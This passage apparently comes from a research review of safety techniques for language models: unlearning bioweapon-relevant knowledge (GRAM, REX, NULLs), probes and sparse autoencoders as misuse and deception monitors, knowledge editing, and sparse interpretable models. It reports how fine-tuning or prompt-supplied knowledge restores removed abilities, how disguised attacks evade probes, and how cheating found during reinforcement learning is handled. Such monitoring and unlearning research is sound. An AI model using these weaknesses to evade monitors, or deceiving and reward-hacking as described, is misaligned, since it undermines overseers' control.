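Larger models resisted fine-tuning better partly because the attack was weaker relative to their training data. The attacker always had half a million tokens, about a fifth of the smallest model's training data on each subject but only 0.2% of the largest model's. That is realistic for an attacker with a fixed collection of papers, but not for one whose resources grow with the models.

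The ratios are also relative to an ordinary model of the same size, which improves with size too. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A model's usefulness to someone trying to make a weapon depends on its absolute ability, so a falling ratio doesn't by itself mean falling risk.

Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will. All the results measure how well a model predicts text, and nobody has tested whether deleting a module stops a model from helping with a real task. It is also unknown whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

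The method has drawn interest partly because anyone can download open-weight models and strip their safeguards. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from the method's developers, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei named GRAM as one promising way to make such models safer. A model's developer would delete the modules containing dangerous knowledge before releasing the weights.

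### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to be in place before pretraining begins. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, introduced REX, which works on mixture-of-experts models that already exist. It has four stages:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router favours most on dangerous text compared with general text. Copy them into eight new experts, and weaken the originals by scaling them down.
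2. Continue training with masks. Dangerous text can change only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. Extra loss terms teach the router to send dangerous text to the new experts.
3. Cut out the new experts, then clean up the remaining model with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal representations.
4. Put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model on instructions, and cut them out again to make the public version.

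In four of the six experiments, including both with the model Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero in the second stage. In those four, the new experts stayed near-copies of the old ones, and "relocating" the knowledge meant copying it, weakening the original, and redirecting the text.

The main test is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons, on which random guessing scores 25%. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, before the final fine-tuning. MMLU measures general knowledge.

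| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts cut out, no clean-up | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Clean-up only, on the original model | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts cut out, then clean-up | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Cleaned-up model with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

In the headline comparison, between the last two rows, cutting out the new experts lowers the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by less than 3. The MMLU score is then 5.2 points lower than the original model's.

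Removing the experts lowered the score only to 62.9%, which kept about two thirds of the original model's margin over guessing. The clean-up step removed most of the rest. Jin and colleagues explain that some of the knowledge stays in the old experts and some in parts that the second stage never changes, such as attention.

They also argue that the jump from 32.4% to 80.8% shows that the new experts store the knowledge, but there is another possible explanation. The clean-up trains a few early layers to scramble dangerous text. Once the new experts are back, the router sends most dangerous text to them, so it largely bypasses the experts that scramble it. Later layers could then use knowledge they had all along. Before the clean-up, the new experts made a difference of only 18.9 points, which may be a better estimate of how much knowledge they hold. They do hold something specific, though.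 In another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered WMDP-Bio to 64.3%, while removing the same number of random old experts left it at 78.9%.

### Whether the removal lasts

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data that excluded the life sciences. The table shows Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio scores before and after this fine-tuning. RMU alone was the best of nine other unlearning methods before the fine-tuning.

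| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then cut | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned after the cut | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |

The model treated with RMU recovered almost all its dangerous knowledge without any further training on biology, so RMU must have left most of that knowledge in place. REX did much better, especially with the new experts attached, because dangerous text then mostly updates parameters that the developer will delete. The advantage was smaller in Intern-S2, where the WMDP-Bio score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% even with the new experts attached.

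The 42.8% figure applies to fine-tuning by the developer. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the new experts and can only fine-tune what is left, so 63.0% better indicates what might happen after release. A malicious user could also fine-tune on biology, which Jin and colleagues did not try. GRAM's attack test is stronger in that respect, though it uses much smaller models and measures only text prediction.

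### A compartment for every document

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, describe NULLs, a concurrent method that lets a model forget single documents. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each of its MLPs has 500 shared units that always run and a pool of 8,000 units called sinks. Each article uses 100 of the sinks, picked by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title.

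Unlike GRAM, NULLs lets all gradients reach the shared units. If a fact appears in only one article, both the shared units and the article's sinks start to learn it. But training on millions of other articles keeps disturbing the shared units, so the sinks learn the fact first and leave little for the shared units to learn. If a fact appears in many articles, training regularly reinforces it in the shared units, so it stays there.

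Ghosal and colleagues made the model forget an article by running it with the sinks of the most similar other article. The model lost most facts found only in the forgotten article but kept facts that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without the article. In a second experiment, they treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's sinks off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning reversed a standard unlearning method within ten steps. NULLs matched an ordinary model on four general tests.

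This suits a publisher who wants an article removed, but it works poorly for dangerous knowledge. Facts about a virus usually appear in many documents, so NULLs would tend to keep them in the shared units. A developer could define all of virology as one source, but only before training, because Ghosal and colleagues have no solution for requests that don't match a predefined source.

Permanent deletion is also awkward because each article uses 1.25% of the sinks, and setting them to zero damages every other article that shares them. About 55 unrelated deletions would remove half the sinks. The developer could instead leave the sinks in place but switched off, but then anyone with the weights and the code could work out from an article's title which sinks to switch on.

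### Where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap

Much of the performance lost with REX is in subjects close to the one it removes. Qwen3.5's score on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its average on all other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. In Intern-S2, the clean-up step alone left the biology and health score at 85.8%, compared with 68.2% for full REX. But after fine-tuning, the WMDP-Bio score rose back to 81.0% with the clean-up alone and only to 55.0% with full REX, so the clean-up alone had mostly hidden the dangerous knowledge. It may be impossible to remove that knowledge thoroughly without also losing a good deal of ordinary biology.

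GRAM reduces this loss because vetted users can have the module switched back on. Everyone else, such as a student or a small clinic, would still go without it. The modules are also divided by subject, so papers on vaccines train the same virology module as papers that could help someone make a virus more dangerous, and a user with access to the module gets both kinds of knowledge. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, which would limit filtering as much as GRAM.

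### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A user can also give the model the missing knowledge. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues announced GRAM on the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter asked whether the method would still be useful once models can learn continually or work out missing facts for themselves. Someone replied that it would, because a user would have to feed in large amounts of virology, which takes computing time, and the company running the model could monitor the prompts and intervene.

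This is a reasonable defence for a model that runs on the developer's servers. For an open-weight model, nobody monitors the prompts, and the user only has to cover the cost and find the right material. A more capable model would probably also need less material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project that filters dangerous biology out of pretraining data, combined filtering with other defences. One of the models it released is strongly filtered and also has circuit breaking, which is additional training that disrupts the model's processing of harmful content. The project reports that this model is better at resisting attacks that supply the knowledge in the prompt.

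### Dispositions without a labelled corpus

GRAM and REX both start from a collection of texts on the subject to be removed. Journals and archives already sort papers on virology or cybersecurity, but no archive collects examples of a model's own tendency to deceive. Texts about deception, such as novels and accounts of fraud trials, would be a poor substitute because a module trained on them would probably contain knowledge of how people lie. A model needs that knowledge to recognize lies, and deleting the module might leave the model's own tendency to deceive intact.

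The alternative is to label the behaviour when it appears during training. Ward and colleagues did this by routing the cheating that a monitor caught into a removable adapter. What the adapter learned sometimes carried over to other kinds of cheating in other tasks, so it may have captured something broader than a single trick. In inoculation prompting, a simpler method, the training prompts request the unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. In a version of the arithmetic task where only half the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting worked as well as routing and needed no removable parts. In the main version, where every prompt allowed cheating, it reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

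Ward and colleagues could also check their result, because a hidden test showed whether each solution was genuine. There is no such test for deception in general. A monitor would miss the most skilful deception during training, and after deleting the adapter, the developer could not reliably tell how much deception was left.

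## What localization adds to monitoring and editing

Structured training is most clearly useful for removal. Overseers can already monitor and edit ordinary models, so structured training helps with those jobs only if it improves on existing methods.

### Probes on ordinary models

Google uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use the activations of one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes those activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation.

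Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so it can miss a short harmful request in a long document. Suppose a prompt contains a ten-token harmful request whose tokens score 5 each and 990 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each. The average is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, which looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which here is 5.

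The table compares three probes with a prompted classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same requests. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The disguised attacks are requests that another model rewrote as part of a story.

| Monitor | Overall error | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
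| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 3.53% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Preferred probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 2.04% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe came close to Flash's accuracy at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for most requests and sending the uncertain 8% to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of error are wide. Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness.

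An overseer trying to catch a model's own misconduct may have only a few examples of it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes under this constraint on Llama-3.3-70B, using questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally but falsely under pressure. When only one to ten dishonest answers were available for training, using 340 honest answers rather than an equally small number raised the best probes' AUC by 0.055 on average. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) In a separate test on spam, probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. This is encouraging, but Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept and that success with it doesn't guarantee success with new and complex kinds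 of misconduct.

Probes can also work on data unlike their training examples. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tests probes that recognize conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user, and reports an average AUC above 0.91 on such data. Medium-sized language models used as monitors did about as well but needed far more computation.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a case in which an AUC of 0.998 did not show that a probe was identifying malicious content. In another case it cites, a monitor had an AUC of 0.94, but acting on its warnings made an agent less successful. A probe can also go out of date when the developer updates the model.

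### Sparse autoencoders as monitors

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which covered 113 classification tasks, mainly with the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. In theory they should help, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary probes and then from the same set plus autoencoder probes. With plenty of data, an autoencoder probe won on 14 tasks, but adding this option slightly lowered average performance on the test data. It also brought no consistent gain when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

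The features helped Kantamneni and colleagues diagnose a probe's mistakes. One probe was for detecting the phrase "living room", but one of its eight features responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on texts whose language the researchers had changed. However, they could usually get similar insights from simpler methods.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some components frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones at isolating concepts and changing a model's behaviour, so good scores on those tests don't show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. The evidence is more favourable for steering (changing a model's activations to influence its output), where *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

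### What a quiet module shows

A structured model would give the overseer another signal, the activity of a module, but it wouldn't necessarily save any labelling. A probe needs a few labelled examples after training, whereas gradient routing needs labels on much of the relevant data during training. EMO's experts need no subject labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each expert does.

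The main advantage of a module is that an overseer can delete it and measure what the model can still do. If the module's output is exactly zero on some later input, the model computes the same answer as it would with the module deleted, so the overseer can use those measurements to judge what the model can do in that case. A low probe score provides no such guarantee, because the probe isn't part of the model's computation.

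A quiet module is stronger evidence that a model isn't using a capability if deleting the module removes that capability. GRAM's model could still predict virology papers fairly well with its virology module off, so a quiet virology module would not rule out that the model was using virology. A quiet "forget" adapter in Ward and colleagues' reinforcement-learning test would be better evidence that the model wasn't cheating, because deleting the adapter nearly eliminated the cheating. In both cases, the output has to be zero or very close to it, since even a weak connection can carry a lot of information.

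Deception is harder to test for, because nobody can be sure of catching every case. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a module is active in 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. The probability of deception rises from 0.1% to about 8% when the module is active, and falls to about 0.01% when it is inactive. But if the module is active in only half of deceptive answers, the probability falls only to about 0.05% when it is inactive. For both modules and probes, the overseer can measure the detection rate only on deception that someone has recognized, and the rate may be much lower for the rest.

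None of the studies of structured networks described so far compares a safety monitor on a structured model with the same monitor on a matched ordinary one. The 2026 audit of topographic vision models compared interventions, not monitors. *Topoformer* comes closest, but its classifiers detected properties of sentences rather than misconduct, and they performed about equally well on both kinds of model. The layout of a model's units can't by itself help a newly fitted probe.

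### Where a fact is and where an edit works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive assumption that someone who wants to change a fact in a model should first find where the model stores it. The tests used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it reproduced correctly.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns. If the probability rises to 0.462, the tracing effect is (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5. A large effect suggests that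 those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing the MLP of one layer at a time. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The size of the tracing effect in a layer was a poor guide to how well edits there worked. In layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

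One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, the conclusion also held for a second model and dataset, and for other measures, such as whether an edit carried over to rephrased questions and left similar facts unchanged.

Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that should depend more on where a fact is stored, including erasing or strengthening it. Across all tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In that case, an edit can succeed without changing the stored fact, which may be acceptable for correcting an error but not for removing dangerous knowledge.

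### Later replies

How closely tracing matches the layers where edits work best varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two in LLaDA and Dream, models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream worked well over a much wider range of layers.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied conflicts between facts that were true at different times. In all four models tested, a learned correction worked at least as well in an early layer as in the layer where patching worked best, even though patching the early layer had almost no effect. In Mistral, the correction worked on 45.1% of new cases in the early layer and 32.4% in the layer where patching worked best. The layer that most affects an answer when patched therefore need not be the best place for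 a fixed correction.

A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited location performs the function in question. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model to behave as desired. An overseer who changes a model's behaviour by editing its supposed honesty module should therefore check whether an equally well-optimized edit elsewhere has the same effect.

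*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested localization using a human overseer's corrections of failures by language-model agents. It compared fine-tuning on the corrections across the model with fine-tuning only the layers that earlier tests had identified as causally important. The paper concludes that localized editing has real but limited benefits. Two rules for predicting when it would help failed on new model families, so a developer would have to try both kinds of fine-tuning to see which works better.

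### Edits that last

Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the model's answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) also tested whether the original fact remained in the model. They edited facts about which sport an athlete plays in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Earlier research had divided the recall of such facts into two steps. First, some MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the token's representation. Later components then extract it and produce the answer.

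To find the layers where the model looks up an athlete's sport, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the sport from each layer and looked for layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers so that the model would associate certain athletes with a different sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing, which tends to favour those close to the output.

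The lookup edits carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other localization methods by more than 40% in producing the new answer. Guo and colleagues also retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original knowledge after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

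Probes showed that this happened because edits guided by tracing mostly changed how the model used the fact. After these edits, the model gave a different answer, but a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers with nearly 100% accuracy. An overseer who monitored only the components near the output could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

These results show that localization can help if it finds the step that retrieves the knowledge. The advantage was small when the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in a given sport, and the relearning result comes from only one of their tasks. On a broader collection of facts, the models failed to relearn after any of the edits, so the relearning test couldn't show which method worked better. Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis, and the equivalent step for something like deception would be harder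 to identify.

### Locations fixed by training

Causal tracing and Guo and colleagues' method both search for a function after training has determined its location. With gradient routing, the developer chooses the location beforehand and so knows where the function should be. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to check how well unlearning methods find their targets.

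Researchers gave models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and used gradient masks to confine each group's details to its own 5% of the eligible parameters. Then they applied three unlearning methods to half the groups and checked whether the methods had changed the right parameters. They measured this with AUC, which here is the probability that a parameter assigned to the forgotten people shows more sign of the edit than one that wasn't.

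On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, barely better than chance. Yet it stopped the model from giving the addresses almost as well as a simple method that was given the correct parameters and scored 0.915. The difference became clearer when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked for each forgotten address 200 times. The model edited using the known location leaked the fewest addresses. On phone and driving-licence numbers, SimNPO generally resisted this attack equally well, so knowing the location didn't always help.

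Boglioni and colleagues chose each group's parameters individually and at random from almost the whole network. The benefit therefore came from knowing which parameters to change. The parameters didn't need to be close together or form a recognizable region.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) found that imposed structure can help unlearning even when the method has no information about that structure. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, applying selective gradient masking to biology for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. More masking made the activations for biology more distinct from those for other subjects. They kept the reserved parameters in place and applied three standard unlearning methods without using the location of those parameters.

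They compared the damage to other subjects when each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the methods, the damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With the third, it was about 1.3 times smaller, but the margins of error overlapped. The comparison may favour the separated models, because each model started from its own loss on biology, and the same rise might leave them with different amounts of knowledge. In Shilov and colleagues' version of the same design, the masked model had learned much less biology than an ordinary one even before ablation. Still, the comparison is the most direct evidence that separating subjects during training makes later edits more precise.

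Hase and colleagues note that better editing methods could also help people who want to give a model harmful beliefs. Similarly, concentrating a safety function in one place can make it easier to disable.

### Training for sparsity

A developer can also make a model easier to read without deciding where its functions go. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, described earlier, do this by removing most connections. The clearest circuit that Gao and colleagues found in them closes a string of Python code with the right quotation mark. One MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.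 Gao and colleagues think that this circuit, unlike their larger one for nested lists, might be possible to understand without examples of the task.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. The main model has five layers and was trained on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but for every token the model keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A neuron that is active this rarely can more easily specialize in one concept. Among 20 neurons examined by hand, one responded to words for planning, another to loud noises and a third to the moral at the end of a story.

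They also measured this with automated interpretation. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the texts that most activated the neuron, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new texts.

| Model | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 |
| Ordinary, same validation loss | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 0.866 |

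The Sparse Transformer scored 43% higher than the ordinary model with the same validation loss, and its margin over guessing was about three and a half times as large. The ordinary model with equally wide MLPs also scored much lower, so width explains little of the difference.

Its circuits were small too. For a prompt about a hungry boy, 11 neurons were enough to give the word "eat" 95% of its original probability. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 other prompts and found a similarly faithful circuit of at most 50 neurons for 14 of them, with a median size of 12. Each circuit explains one prediction, so it may cover only a small part of a broader ability.

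Switching off the 11 neurons in the first example left "eat" with a fifth of its original probability, so the rest of the network could evidently still predict the word to some extent. Even in a model this readable, an overseer who found those neurons inactive could not conclude that the model wouldn't predict "eat".

### What sparsity costs

To reach the same loss as the ordinary model, the Sparse Transformer needed MLPs eight times as wide. Only eight neurons per layer affect the output, but the model still has to compute the activations of all 8,192 to find the largest. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons, and fitted the formula

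loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the MLP's width as a multiple of the model's basic width of 256, and K is the number of active neurons. According to this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 without increasing the loss requires MLPs about 2.3 times as wide. They see this as a sign that larger readable models may be affordable. That would be a much lower cost than the 100 to 1,000 times as much computation that weight-sparse models need, but the evidence comes from five-layer models of simple stories, which have little need for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

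Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse networks, with their irregular connections, will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones, and that training a readable frontier model this way will be infeasible. In their results, though, larger models can be more capable and have smaller circuits at the same time if the number of nonzero weights stays fixed.

Sparse models can also help researchers check the tools they use on ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on an MLP whose output was already a combination of a few known neurons, a structure such autoencoders should recover. Its features matched the true neurons with an average cosine similarity of only 0.465, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Where possible, an overseer should therefore prefer tools that imitate a computation to tools that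 only reconstruct its result.

Gao and colleagues also propose using a sparse model to help explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small functions that translate activations between the two models at every layer. They changed the activation that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

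They suggest training such a bridged model only on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception or refusal. The developer could then keep an efficient ordinary model and use sparsity only where an overseer needs it. So far, they have tried it only on four-layer models and simple rules of Python punctuation.
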